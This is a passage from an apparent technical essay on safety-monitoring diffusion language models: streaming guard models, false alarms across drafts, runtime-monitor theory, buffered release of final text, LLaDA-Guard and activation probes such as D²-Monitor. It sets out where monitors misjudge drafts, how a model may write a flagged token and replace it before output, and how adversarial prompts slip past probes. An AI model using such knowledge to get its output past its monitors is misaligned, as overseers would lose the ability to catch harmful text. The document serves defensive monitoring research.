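Real drafts change like this too. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which DiffusionGemma was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer before the reasoning. By step 4 its leading answer was 9. Over the next three steps it filled in more of the reasoning and changed the answer to 8, which is correct if 400 doesn't count. In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units position. It often wrote the 3 first, used it to compute the later terms, and only then replaced it.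 A monitor checking the drafts for that digit would have flagged text that users would never receive.

Plain masked diffusion has a milder version of the problem. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) notes that decoding normally updates only the masked positions, so visible words stay as they are. But a draft that reads "(blank) mix bleach with vinegar" can still become either a warning or a dangerous instruction, depending on what fills the blank.

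A verdict can be out of date by the time it arrives, because the text may have changed during the check. Yu and colleagues' sentence checker takes 36 milliseconds per check, and a DiffusionGemma denoising step takes about 13.6 milliseconds. If the two ran in parallel at those speeds, the model would complete more than two steps before the verdict came back.

### Where the harm begins

*FreoStream* (2026) defines a streaming monitor as one that judges each new token using the tokens before it and blocks the answer at the first unsafe token. In a draft that is not written left to right, the earlier words may be missing or wrong, and the later words may already be there.

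The "first" harmful token then has at least two meanings, because tokens can be ordered by position or by when they were written. In the second draft of answer A, a reader going from left to right finds nothing wrong with "Always mix bleach with", so the first harmful token is "vinegar", in position 5. But "vinegar" was already there in the first draft, when position 2 held a random word instead of "mix". By the fourth draft, "vinegar" is still in position 5 but is harmless, because the word in position 1 has changed.

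Text that is not written left to right undermines the way developers label training data. The labels in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* come from cutting an answer after each token and continuing it, but in a draft every later position already holds a word, a mask or noise. The nearest equivalent would be to have the model finish a draft from a given step many times and record how often the result is harmful. This would score the whole draft, much like StreamGuard's forecasts, but it wouldn't identify a word where the harm starts.

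### Counting the same word repeatedly

The Streaming Content Monitor ends an answer once it has flagged $k$ tokens. Applied to drafts without any adjustment, the rule would add up flags over positions and also over denoising steps:

$$\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbb{1}\big[c_i^{(s)}\ge\theta\big]\ \ge\ k,$$

where $c_i^{(s)}$ is the score of position $i$ in draft $s$. If the monitor flags "vinegar" in the first three drafts of answer A, the count reaches three, although the answer contains one suspicious word. Li and colleagues chose $k$ from the values 1 to 10. A block of DiffusionGemma takes about 12 steps, so one misjudged word that stayed in place throughout would push the count past any of those settings.

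Resetting the count for each draft fixes the arithmetic, but the monitor then judges only one draft at a time, and its verdict may not hold once the words change.

Counting each position at most once doesn't work well either, because words can change position. In the square-numbers test, the model at first gave about equal probability to a two-digit and a one-digit answer. When the answer became one digit, every later token shifted back by one position. A flagged word that shifted this way would count twice, once at each position.

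Engels and colleagues also found that the model sometimes selects a word before determining its position. When they asked for a function that checks brackets, the model spread the word "bracket" over many neighboring positions in the function's description before settling where it belonged. This could defeat Qwen3Guard's protection against stray alarms, which waits for two flagged tokens in a row. Two neighboring flags are some evidence of a harmful passage in finished text, but in an early draft they may be a single word that the model hasn't placed yet.

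### Text the guard model has never seen

Guard models are trained on finished answers or on clean beginnings of answers. The ordinary detectors that Li and colleagues tested were less accurate even on clean beginnings. A draft with blanks or random words differs more from the training data.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety Reconstructed* how sensitive guard models can be to word order. They took a prompt about someone's credit card details, wrote two variants of it, and revealed each version to several guard models piece by piece. The verdicts depended mostly on the phrase "credit card details", and moving it within the sentence could reverse them. The autoregressive guard models also became extremely confident as soon as a harmful-looking pattern appeared, even when the pattern was misleading. These are a few illustrative prompts, so they don't show how common the problem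 is. But diffusion drafts often contain an alarming phrase before its context is filled in, as when "bleach with vinegar" appears before "Never" in answer A.

Their own guard model, LLaDA-Guard, is a masked diffusion model, so it is used to text with gaps. It masks parts of the text under review and measures how well it can restore them under each of two assumptions:

$$s=\log p(\text{text}\mid\text{context, unsafe})-\log p(\text{text}\mid\text{context, safe}).$$

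A positive score means that "unsafe" explains the text better. LLaDA-Guard had the best average F1 on seven benchmarks that it hadn't trained on. Its confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 9 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for Qwen3Guard.

LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a text, predicts them, and uses the hidden words to score its predictions. It can't score predictions for the gaps in a half-written draft this way, because those words don't exist yet. A developer could try scoring only the visible words, but the benchmark results come from complete texts and don't show how well that would work.

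Random noise is harder to handle than blanks because it can look like content. DiffusionGemma's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*. If a monitor flagged one in a thousand of them regardless of context, a block of 256 random tokens would have a probability of $1-0.999^{256}$, or about 23%, of containing at least one flagged token. The monitor could avoid this noise by reading the model's top prediction at each position instead, but early predictions can still repeat words or mix two versions of a sentence.

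### Rereading and false alarms

Reading a finished block of 256 tokens once costs 256 tokens of work for the guard model. Reading every draft costs far more:

| Drafts checked | Tokens read per block | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (final text only) | 256 | 1% |
| 12 (the average) | 3,072 | 11.4% |
| 48 (the maximum) | 12,288 | 38.3% |

Streaming guard models normally avoid rereading by storing what they have computed for earlier tokens. In the versions of *PGuard* (2026) that keep a running state, for example, every score reflects "the entire processed prefix". If an early word changes, everything stored for the words after it is out of date. In answer A the first word changes, so the guard model has to start over. It can keep what it has stored for finished blocks. Otherwise, the number of tokens it reads would grow even faster. Over three blocks with 12 drafts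 each, it would read 18,432 tokens instead of 9,216.

These totals overstate the delay. A guard model can process all 256 positions of a draft in one pass, while a monitor that follows an autoregressive chatbot token by token needs 256 passes for the same length. On a lightly loaded chip, 12 large passes may well finish sooner than 256 small ones.

Newer decoders can give a monitor more text to check at once. In *Blurring the Block Boundaries*, Mann, Fhima and colleagues (2026) overlap blocks much as Shen and colleagues do, starting the next block once the current one has nearly settled. This makes DiffusionGemma and LLaDA 2.1 between 11.5% and 14.5% faster, with little change in average accuracy. During the overlap, a monitor has to read two drafts to check everything.

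The last column of the table shows the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ drafts, which is $1-0.99^n$ if the guard model wrongly flags 1% of harmless drafts and its errors on different drafts are independent. For an answer of three blocks, or 36 drafts, that chance would be about 30%.

These percentages illustrate only the direction of the effect, because real drafts are correlated. Neighboring drafts share most of their words, so a guard model that passes one will usually pass the next. If it gave all 12 drafts of a harmless answer the same verdict, the false alarm rate would stay at 1%. That 1% is also an assumption, and the rate could easily be higher on noisy text.

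An operator could offset the extra checks by raising the threshold for flagging text, but the guard model would then miss more harmful text. To keep the overall chance of a false flag at 1% across 12 independent drafts, the model could wrongly flag only about one draft in 1,200.

### No checked beginning to keep

When a monitor halts an autoregressive chatbot, everything before the halt is readable text that has already passed the check. Halting a diffusion model in the middle of a block leaves an unfinished draft. Stopping answer A at the third draft and deleting the flagged word, for example, would leave "[Tuesday] mix bleach with". The operator can't show this fragment to anyone, and it hasn't passed the guard model's check.

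When an operator halts generation partway through a block, only the text up to the end of the previous block is usable. An answer of fewer than 256 tokens fits in DiffusionGemma's first block, so halting during that block leaves no usable text. With LLaDA 2.1's Multiple Block Editing, even completed blocks may still change, so the operator first has to know which ones are final.

A diffusion model can lose more text with each retry than the Qwen team's CARE system does, but a second attempt at the block, starting from fresh noise, adds only about a sixth of a second on average.

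### What a monitor can enforce by halting

Computer security researchers have long studied a more general form of this problem, which is what rules a monitor can enforce by watching another program run. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyzes monitors that observe a program step by step and can intervene only by stopping it before a forbidden step. One of the paper's examples is a rule that a program must not send any messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. After the program reads one, the monitor halts it the next time it tries to send a message.

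Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, meaning rules of the form "nothing bad ever happens". The term is technical and has nothing to do with harmful content. Write $\hat P(\tau)$ for "the run $\tau$ obeys the rule", and $\tau\sigma$ for the run $\tau$ followed by further steps $\sigma$. A safety property must satisfy

$$\neg\hat P(\tau)\ \Rightarrow\ \neg\hat P(\tau\sigma)\quad\text{for every }\sigma.$$

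Once a run has broken the rule, nothing later can repair it, and every violation must occur at a definite point. The monitor can't allow a bad beginning, because the program might end before the part that would have made it acceptable.

If each draft counts as one step of a run, answer A breaks the rule "the last draft is harmless" after three drafts but obeys it after four. Because a later step repaired the violation, the rule isn't a safety property, and a monitor that can only halt the run can't enforce it exactly.

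Such a monitor could instead enforce the stricter rule that no draft is ever harmful. This is a safety property, and any answer that obeys it ends up harmless. But it also rules out answer A, which is a good warning. Schneider notes that strict rules in general may forbid runs that do nothing wrong, and that the strictest rule forbids every run.

### Holding text back

A monitor can do more than halt. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, describe four kinds of monitor, by what each may do to the stream of actions that a program attempts:

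| Monitor | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | Halt the program |
| Suppression automaton | Halt the program, or drop single actions |
| Insertion automaton | Halt the program, or add actions |
| Edit automaton | Halt the program, drop actions and add actions |

They require a good monitor to be sound, meaning that everything observable from outside obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that the monitor preserves the meaning of runs that already obeyed the rule. Soundness applies only to the monitor's output, so a program may attempt something forbidden as long as the attempt has no outside effect.

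*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) explains how an edit automaton uses this freedom. The automaton holds back a series of doubtful actions while letting the program carry on as if they had happened. If the series turns out to be acceptable, the automaton releases it. Databases handle transactions in much the same way, making a group of changes visible only once the whole group is valid.

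If every run is finite, edit automata can provably enforce any rule that meets two conditions: a program can decide whether a given run obeys it, and doing nothing obeys it. Chatbot answers are finite, and an empty answer is harmless. A monitor that can hold text back can therefore enforce the rule "the last draft is harmless", provided it can tell harmful text from harmless text.

A literal version of the monitor would release all four drafts of answer A once the fourth had passed, including the three bad ones. The framework lets the designer avoid this by treating runs as equivalent whenever they end in the same text. The monitor can then discard the first three drafts and release only the fourth.

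A monitor can't hold back an email until it sees the reply, because the email has to leave the system to have any effect. The same limit applies to text shown on a user's screen and to commands that a chatbot passes to another program.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) refines Schneider's result by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. Its main example of the second kind is the passing of time. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure", because it can block logins. It can't enforce "every request receives a delivery within three time units", because it can't stop time or force the delivery. Similarly, a chatbot's monitor can guarantee that no text goes out without a check, but it can't also guarantee that the text arrives on time.

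### Following the log of released text

These results suggest watching a different record. Instead of following the draft, the monitor can follow a log of everything the system has released. Write $R_n$ for the first $n$ pieces of text in the log. Before the system sends the next piece, $r_{n+1}$, the guard model reads it together with what has already gone out:

$$\text{send } r_{n+1}\ \text{ only if the guard model passes }\ R_n r_{n+1}.$$

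"Nothing harmful is ever released" is a safety property of this log because no later step can remove a harmful piece once a user has received it. Schneider's simplest monitor is therefore enough. Another part of the system, such as a buffer, holds each block until it is final, and the monitor only decides whether to release it. Answer A enters the log as "Never mix bleach with vinegar" and passes. The monitor blocks answer B based on its final text, regardless of its first three drafts.

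The log also makes all four assumptions behind streaming moderation true again. It grows only at the end, users read it in the order in which it grew, the guard model reads each word once, and the text that remains after a halt has already passed moderation. For the three-block answer, the guard model reads 768 tokens instead of 9,216. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 3% instead of 30%.

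Existing guard models can check committed blocks without retraining. A committed block and the blocks before it form an ordinary beginning of an answer, which is what the Streaming Content Monitor and Qwen3Guard-Stream were trained to judge, so they can read it from left to right as if an autoregressive model had written it. The proofs assume a monitor that can always tell whether text breaks the rule, but guard models still make their usual errors. In practice, the log guarantees that text the guard model flags never reaches the user, but harmful text it misses still will.

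The guarantee also depends on the log being complete. Suppose a system releases "Never mix bleach with vinegar", and the model then changes "Never" to "Always" in the completed block. If the system sends the user that one-word correction, the correction is also a release. "Always" would pass on its own, so the guard model has to check the whole sentence as it will appear after the correction. An operator who streams drafts to users while they are still changing, as Inception has offered to do with Mercury, releases every draft. All of them then belong in the log, and the guard model again has to check all 12 drafts of an average block.

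## The case for checking text only once it is final

The simplest redesign, which follows from the log of released text, is for the operator to hide every draft and have an ordinary guard model check the text once it is final. The model can check one committed block at a time or the whole answer.

Guard models made for complete answers raise false alarms on partial text, and waiting until the text is final avoids many of them. On the StreamSafe test set, for example, WildGuard scored an F1 of 95.4 on complete answers. But Yu and colleagues found that when it judged answers sentence by sentence, it wrongly flagged 45% of the safe ones at least once.

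*PGuard* raises the usual objection that checking only final text can identify unsafe content only after the model has generated it. But if the text is still in a buffer, no user has seen it, and late detection wastes only computing time. In tests by Yu and colleagues, stopping unsafe answers early saved between 64 and 451 tokens per answer, depending on the benchmark. A chatbot that writes 89 tokens per second takes about five seconds to write 451 tokens. DiffusionGemma, at about 1,500 tokens per second, takes 0.3 seconds.

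### Checking each block before release

The block version works like this:

1. The model refines a block until its text is final. No draft leaves the server.
2. The software joins the block to the user's prompt and all earlier blocks.
3. The guard model classifies the joined text as safe or unsafe.
4. If the verdict is safe, the software releases the new block.
5. If the verdict is unsafe, the software deletes the block. It then either has the model write the block again from fresh noise or ends the answer there.

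The model can start generating the next block while the guard model checks the previous one. If the guard model classifies the previous block as unsafe, the software deletes both.

Rewriting a block is quick, but every attempt gives the guard model another chance to miss harmful text. If the model keeps writing harmful blocks and the guard model misses 10% of them, with independent errors, harmful text gets through 10% of the time with one attempt and 27% of the time with up to three. An operator should therefore allow very few retries.

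Whole-answer checking follows the same steps but treats the answer as a single unit. *PLLuM* (2025), a report on a family of Polish language models, describes software that waits for the complete answer and runs all its checks in one pass. If a check fails, the software can send a fixed message or ask the model to repair the answer, in which case it checks the new version before sending it.

### Harm spread across blocks

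Suppose the first block of an answer identifies the contents of bottle A as bleach and bottle B as vinegar, and the third block is an instruction to pour A into B in a small closed room. Each block looks harmless by itself. The guard model can detect the danger only if it reads them together, so step 2 joins them.

Rereading everything at each check means processing 2,560 tokens instead of 1,024 for an answer of four full blocks. Showing the guard model only the new block and a fixed stretch of the text before it would reduce this work, but Frost explains that this fails for pattern matching because a forbidden passage can span more text than any fixed stretch. Frost's monitor instead carries forward a record of what it has matched so far. Guard models that store their computation for committed blocks can do something similar.

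When blocks are large, rereading the text may be a faster way to check it against a list of forbidden patterns than using a record-keeping monitor. On a 16,384-character text arriving in 64-character chunks, Frost measured 30 milliseconds for the monitor and 97 for rereading. With 512-character chunks, the monitor took 29 milliseconds and rereading took 12. A block of 256 tokens is larger still, at roughly 1,000 characters of English.

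Joining the blocks doesn't help with text that the user already has. In the example, the guard model can withhold the third block, but the user has received the first two. That does little harm because they only describe two bottles. It matters more for a long set of dangerous instructions, which the guard model may not flag until step nine of ten. Checking the whole answer before the user sees it avoids this problem, so it is the better choice for subjects where partial instructions are dangerous.

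### Blocks that end in the middle of a sentence

Blocks have a fixed length, so a boundary can fall anywhere in a sentence. One block might end with "For a stronger cleaner, mix bleach with", and the next might begin with "cold water" or "vinegar". The guard model has to classify the first block without the words that follow.

The model is also least certain at the end of a block. *Beyond Block Boundaries* (Mou and Wei, 2026) measured this on the smaller LLaDA 2.1 model, using competition mathematics problems and blocks of 32 tokens. It expressed uncertainty as the number of equally likely words the model was in effect choosing between. This number averaged 1.03 in the first quarter of a block and 1.80 in the last quarter, and it reached 2.92 at the final position. When the model could see the text that followed the block, its predictions shifted about 61 times as much in the last quarter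 as in the first. The last few words of a block are therefore the hardest to judge and the most likely to be wrong.

The operator can release each block up to its last complete sentence and hold the rest until the next block is ready, much as sentence-level guards do with autoregressive text. With 256-token blocks, this delays a small part of the text by about a sixth of a second. It works less well with short blocks. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) gives 32 tokens as the typical block size for LLaDA 2.1, and some blocks of that size won't contain the end of a sentence. The operator could group eight blocks and check 256 tokens at a time.

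### Finished blocks that can still change

Block-by-block checking assumes that a finished block won't change. Edits inside a block are harmless if they end before the check. For example, *Beyond Replacement* (2026) extends LLaDA 2.1 so that it can delete and insert tokens as well as replace them, which shifts the words that follow to new positions. These shifts would cause errors in a monitor that tracks flagged positions across drafts, but they don't affect a guard model that checks the block only once it is finished.

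Multiple Block Editing, which lets LLaDA 2.1 revise earlier blocks, does break the assumption. Developers have good reasons to use it. In one of Mou and Wei's examples, the model finished a block of code without a pair of parentheses because the exponent that required them only appeared in the next block. Reopening the earlier block fixed the error. Their full method raised the smaller model's average score on 12 benchmarks from 61.5 to 64.2 and kept 87% to 97% of its speed.

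The method also limits how far back an edit can go. The basic version can change only the block just before the newest one, and the wider version can change the last three. An operator can therefore treat a block as final once the model has written three more blocks and finished editing them. With 32-token blocks, the released text would lag 96 tokens behind the model, or about a quarter of a second at the 375 tokens per second that the developers of DiffusionGemma measured for the larger LLaDA 2.1 model.

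The operator could also lock each block when releasing it, which would prevent later corrections. If neither option is acceptable, the software can still wait until all editing has stopped and then check the whole answer.

### How long the user waits

If a model writes $v$ tokens per second and one check takes $g$ seconds, a user waits $L/v+g$ seconds for an answer of $L$ tokens that is checked once at the end. If the system instead checks and releases the answer in blocks of $B$ tokens, the first block arrives after $B/v+g$ seconds. The last block arrives no later than the full answer would with a single check, as long as each check finishes before the model finishes writing the next block.

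At 1,500 tokens per second, DiffusionGemma writes a block of 256 tokens in 0.17 seconds and an answer of 1,000 tokens in 0.67 seconds. Chen, in *Mercury 2*, puts typical autoregressive speeds at 60 to 100 tokens per second. An autoregressive model running at 89 tokens per second takes 11.2 seconds to write the same 1,000-token answer.

The guard model adds less than a tenth of a second if it only has to produce a label. *RealGuard* (2026) measured average delays of 29, 50 and 68 milliseconds for guard models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Long answers would take the guard model longer to process.

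With a delay of 68 milliseconds, the waits for an answer of 1,000 tokens are:

| Model and type of check | First text arrives | Last text arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, whole answer | 0.73 s | 0.73 s |
| Diffusion, block by block | 0.24 s | 0.73 s |
| Autoregressive, whole answer | 11.3 s | 11.3 s |
| Autoregressive, one ten-token sentence at a time | 0.18 s | 11.3 s |

Checking the whole answer before showing any of it leaves the screen blank for more than 11 seconds with an autoregressive chatbot, but with a fast diffusion model it delays the first words by only half a second compared with block-by-block checking. Many chat users would barely notice that delay, and no part of a harmful answer would reach them before the guard model had checked all of it.

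Guard models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict are much slower than ordinary ones. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports 664 milliseconds per check for such a model and 67 for an ordinary one, on a single H100 chip. The slower check would fall behind text generation if it ran on every block, but running it once at the end roughly doubles the wait for a 1,000-token answer, to 1.3 seconds.

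Complete services are slower than these calculations suggest, but the gap remains large. The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* reports Inception's own figures for total waiting time: 1.7 seconds for Mercury 2, 14.4 for Gemini 3 Flash and 23.4 for Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning. Checking the finished answer with even the slow guard model would bring Mercury 2's total to about 2.4 seconds.

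### When waiting stops being cheap

With reasoning switched on, DiffusionGemma writes an average of 7,534 tokens in 5.9 seconds per problem on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*. The harder Codeforces problems take 12.2 seconds. If the operator hides the reasoning, users have to wait for it anyway, and moderation delays only the answer that follows. If the operator normally shows the reasoning, checking the whole answer at once means users see a blank screen for several seconds instead of visible progress, so block-by-block checking is the better choice.

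The figure of 1,500 tokens per second is for a chip that serves one request at a time. As more users share the chip, each one's text arrives more slowly. If the speed for each user fell to 300 tokens per second, a 1,000-token answer would take 3.3 seconds. The guard model may also have its own queue.

An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly to carry out a task. Ermon, in *Introducing Mercury 2*, points out that in such loops delay "compounds across every step, every user, every retry". Inception says that one search request can trigger dozens of calls. Thirty checks of 68 milliseconds each would add about two seconds. But holding back a command until it is complete usually adds no delay, since most programs can't act on half a command. The operator can also check only the text that the agent sends outside the server.

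Inception's voice customers want the model to respond within about half a second, according to Chen. Chen describes a typical turn as about 100 tokens of reasoning and 50 spoken tokens, which fit in a single DiffusionGemma block. Writing and checking them would take about 0.24 seconds, so ordinary checking is fast enough even for speech. There would be no time to spare if the model reasoned for a thousand tokens, and a guard model that takes 664 milliseconds exceeds the half-second limit by itself.

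### LLaDA-Guard: a diffusion model as the judge

An operator who waits for final text can also use a guard model that needs complete text, such as LLaDA-Guard, the masked diffusion model built by Lek and colleagues. LLaDA-Guard compares how well the labels "unsafe" and "safe" each explain the text.

To judge an answer, the software places the label "unsafe" next to the prompt and the answer, hides 15% of the answer's tokens, and records the probability that the model gives to each hidden token. It does this three times with different tokens hidden, then repeats the procedure with the label "safe". For a label $y$ and an answer of $n$ tokens, the score is

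$$\hat\ell(y)=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{n}{|S_k|}\sum_{i\in S_k}\log p\big(x^i\mid \text{prompt, visible words},y\big),$$

where $S_k$ is the set of hidden positions in round $k$. The fraction $n/|S_k|$ scales the result up from the hidden tokens to the whole answer. The estimated probability that the answer is unsafe is

$$P(\text{unsafe})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},\qquad s=\hat\ell(\text{unsafe})-\hat\ell(\text{safe}).$$

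For example, suppose an answer has 20 tokens and three are hidden in each round. If the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens add up to −4.0 on average under "unsafe" and −4.3 under "safe", the difference of 0.3, scaled up by 20/3, gives $s=2$ and an 88% probability that the answer is unsafe.

Lek and colleagues trained the model on 40,000 examples to push the two scores apart in the right direction and to restore the text well under the correct label. They argue that a model that must account for every word is less likely to depend on a few alarming phrases. As a check, they had the same trained model predict the label directly, and it did worse on all five datasets in that comparison.

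Of the seven benchmarks in the main tests, three contain user prompts (ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation and XSTest) and three contain chatbot answers (SafeRLHF, BeaverTails and XSTest-Response). The seventh, PHTest, contains only harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito". Here are the averages for LLaDA-Guard and two strong competitors:

| | LLaDA-Guard | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard (8B) |
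|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on prompts | 80.5 | 79.2 | 76.0 |
| F1 on answers | 89.3 | 90.4 | 89.5 |
| PHTest prompts correctly passed | 87.9% | 77.0% | 80.2% |
| Calibration error, all seven benchmarks | 0.0875 | 0.1091 | 0.1384 |
| Calibration error, answers only | 0.070 | 0.069 | 0.089 |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a guard model is 90% confident in a set of verdicts and 80% of them are correct, the gap for that set is 0.10. LLaDA-Guard has the lowest overall calibration error of the 13 guard models tested, at 0.0875, followed by Llama Guard 3 at 0.0951. Good calibration helps an operator set a threshold, such as releasing an answer only if the risk is below 5%.

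LLaDA-Guard's lead in F1 comes from the prompt datasets, though. On answers, WildGuard scores slightly higher and is equally well calibrated.

LLaDA-Guard's main strength in judging answers is that an unsafe prompt misleads it less than it misleads some other guard models. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe answers with a safe prompt and with an unsafe one. The unsafe prompt raised the share of answers flagged as unsafe by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. A guard model that is easily misled in this way may block a chatbot's refusal because the user asked for something harmful. NemoGuard and ShieldGemma, which use separate instructions for judging answers, hardly changed their verdicts.

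LLaDA-Guard also held up better than several competitors when a long harmless passage followed the decisive phrase. That test used prompts, but a guard model could have a similar problem when checking a long answer all at once.

The main drawback is the extra computation. With two labels and three rounds, a check takes six passes through an 8-billion-parameter model, while an ordinary guard model typically needs one. The passes can run in parallel, and Lek and colleagues don't report the delay in milliseconds. If each pass took 68 milliseconds and they ran one after another, a check would take about 0.4 seconds. That is acceptable once per answer but too slow for every block. The tests also covered only English and included no attackers who adapt to the guard model.

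### Falling back to left-to-right writing

An operator may still need to stream text word by word under a token-level monitor, perhaps because a customer's rules require the monitor. DiffusionGemma can do this without a second model. It has the same architecture as Gemma 4, so it can still generate text one token at a time.

Left-to-right writing is much slower, and its effect on quality depends on the comparison. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives scores for 20 benchmarks with reasoning switched on. Left-to-right writing beat diffusion on 19 of them but fell short of the original Gemma 4 on all 20. These are some of the results:

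| | DiffusionGemma, diffusion | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 97.4 | 97.2 | 98.7 |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 |

At 204 tokens per second, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 4.9 seconds instead of 0.7. Existing monitors can keep up with this speed, because a ten-token sentence takes 49 milliseconds to write and Yu and colleagues measured 36 milliseconds for one check.

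If an operator needed left-to-right text for every request, Gemma 4 would be the better choice because it is faster and more accurate. The fallback makes sense when only some requests need left-to-right text, because one set of weights can then serve both modes. The operator would have to choose the mode before the answer is generated, and Mishra and colleagues found that it is hard to tell from a prompt whether the answer will be harmful. Many harmless requests would therefore go to the slower mode, but their users would still get an answer, about four seconds later for every 1,000 tokens.

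## The case for monitoring the model's internal states

A diffusion language model runs its whole draft through the network at every denoising step, and each pass produces thousands of internal numbers per token that a check of the final text ignores. If harmful content can be detected from those numbers, an operator could monitor them with almost no extra computation and might catch harm that is disguised in the finished text.

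### How a probe works

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and recalculates the list at every layer. These numbers are the model's activations, and each hidden state in the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA models has about 4,000 of them.

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations instead of text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in a hidden state $h$ by a learned weight and adds up the results:

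$$z=w^\top h+b,\qquad P(\text{unsafe})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on labeled examples and leaves the language model unchanged. The probe's decision boundary is at $z=0$, where it gives a 50% probability that the example is unsafe. An example's margin is its signed distance from this boundary. The probability is close to 100% when the margin is large and positive, close to 0% when it is large and negative, and close to 50% when it is near zero.

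Probes need little extra computation because they use internal states the model has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a linear probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

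### Counting hesitation

An autoregressive model produces one new hidden state per layer for each token it writes. A diffusion model recalculates the hidden states of the whole draft at every step, so a probe can track how they change. *D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor based on these changes.

At each denoising step $s$, D²-Monitor takes the hidden states from one layer and averages them over all positions. A linear probe turns the average into a margin $d_s$. On some prompts the margin stays far from zero throughout. On others it repeatedly comes close to zero, and Liu and colleagues call this hesitation. A step is hesitant if its margin is smaller than a threshold $\tau$ in either direction, and the monitor counts the hesitant steps:

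$$n_\tau=\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbb{1}\big[\,|d_s|<\tau\,\big].$$

The count decides which probe gives the verdict:

1. If $n_\tau$ is at most a limit $\lambda$, the linear probe decides by majority vote over the steps.
2. If $n_\tau$ is above $\lambda$, the monitor takes the shortest unbroken run of steps that contains all the hesitant ones and gives it to a larger probe, which decides.

Here is an invented trajectory of ten steps, with $\tau=0.5$ and $\lambda=3$. Positive margins mean unsafe.

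| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.4 | −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| Hesitant | | | yes | yes | yes | yes | | yes | | |

A probe that read only the last step would classify this as unsafe, while a majority vote would classify it as safe, by six steps to four. Five steps are hesitant, which is over the limit $\lambda$, so the larger probe reads steps 3 to 8 (including step 7, which wasn't hesitant) and makes the final decision. If $\lambda$ had been 5, the majority vote would have stood.

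Liu and colleagues tested two larger probes. One averages the hidden states in the run and passes the result through a small neural network. The other learns how much weight to give each step. They trained both only on examples with at least one hesitant step. To find these examples, they split the training data into parts and scored each part with a linear probe trained on the rest, because a probe's margins on its own training data would make it look too confident. They set $\tau$ so that about half the examples had a hesitant step.

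### How well D²-Monitor works

Hesitation predicts errors. The linear probe's F1 was 10 to 14 points lower on hesitant trajectories than on steady ones. When Liu and colleagues sorted trajectories by the number of hesitant steps, the gap between those with the most and those with the fewest reached about 30 points. This is partly expected, since any classifier makes most of its mistakes near its decision boundary. But the count also helps identify attacks. About 47% of the test prompts in WildGuardMix, one of the datasets, are adversarial, meaning they were written to get past safety measures. Among the prompts that D²-Monitor sent to the larger probe, the share was between 64% and 88%.

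The main experiments used four LLaDA models with 8 to 16 billion parameters and compared D²-Monitor with eight simpler probes. Liu and colleagues trained and tested the monitors on WildGuardMix and on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts. They used a third dataset, OpenAI-Moderation, only to test whether the monitors worked on unfamiliar data. The table gives macro F1 on the first two datasets, using the better version of D²-Monitor in each row.

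| Dataset and model | Linear probe, last step | Linear probe, average of all steps | Best of the eight baselines | D²-Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, LLaDA-8B-Base | 83.7 | 85.3 | 87.2 | 89.1 |
| WildGuardMix, LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 86.6 | 87.6 | 87.9 | 89.5 |
| WildGuardMix, LLaDA-1.5 | 87.9 | 87.4 | 88.0 | 89.4 |
| WildGuardMix, LLaDA-2.0-mini | 76.1 | 79.4 | 80.8 | 83.5 |
| ToxicChat, LLaDA-8B-Base | 74.6 | 76.3 | 86.3 | 88.3 |
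| ToxicChat, LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 76.0 | 77.2 | 87.6 | 90.3 |
| ToxicChat, LLaDA-1.5 | 75.0 | 76.1 | 87.8 | 90.4 |
| ToxicChat, LLaDA-2.0-mini | 79.8 | 80.8 | 83.9 | 87.4 |

The first two columns of scores are the most direct test of whether the trajectory matters. Averaging over all steps beat reading only the last step in seven of eight comparisons, by 1.0 to 3.3 points, and lost by half a point in the eighth. So the earlier steps hold extra evidence, but not a lot. D²-Monitor beat the best baseline in every row, by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

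The monitor uses at most 0.93 million parameters per prompt on average, about 0.01% of an 8-billion-parameter model. The larger probe can have up to 1.59 million parameters, but it runs on only some prompts. Once the model has finished generating text, the version that averages hidden states returns a verdict in less than a millisecond, and the other version in less than eight milliseconds.

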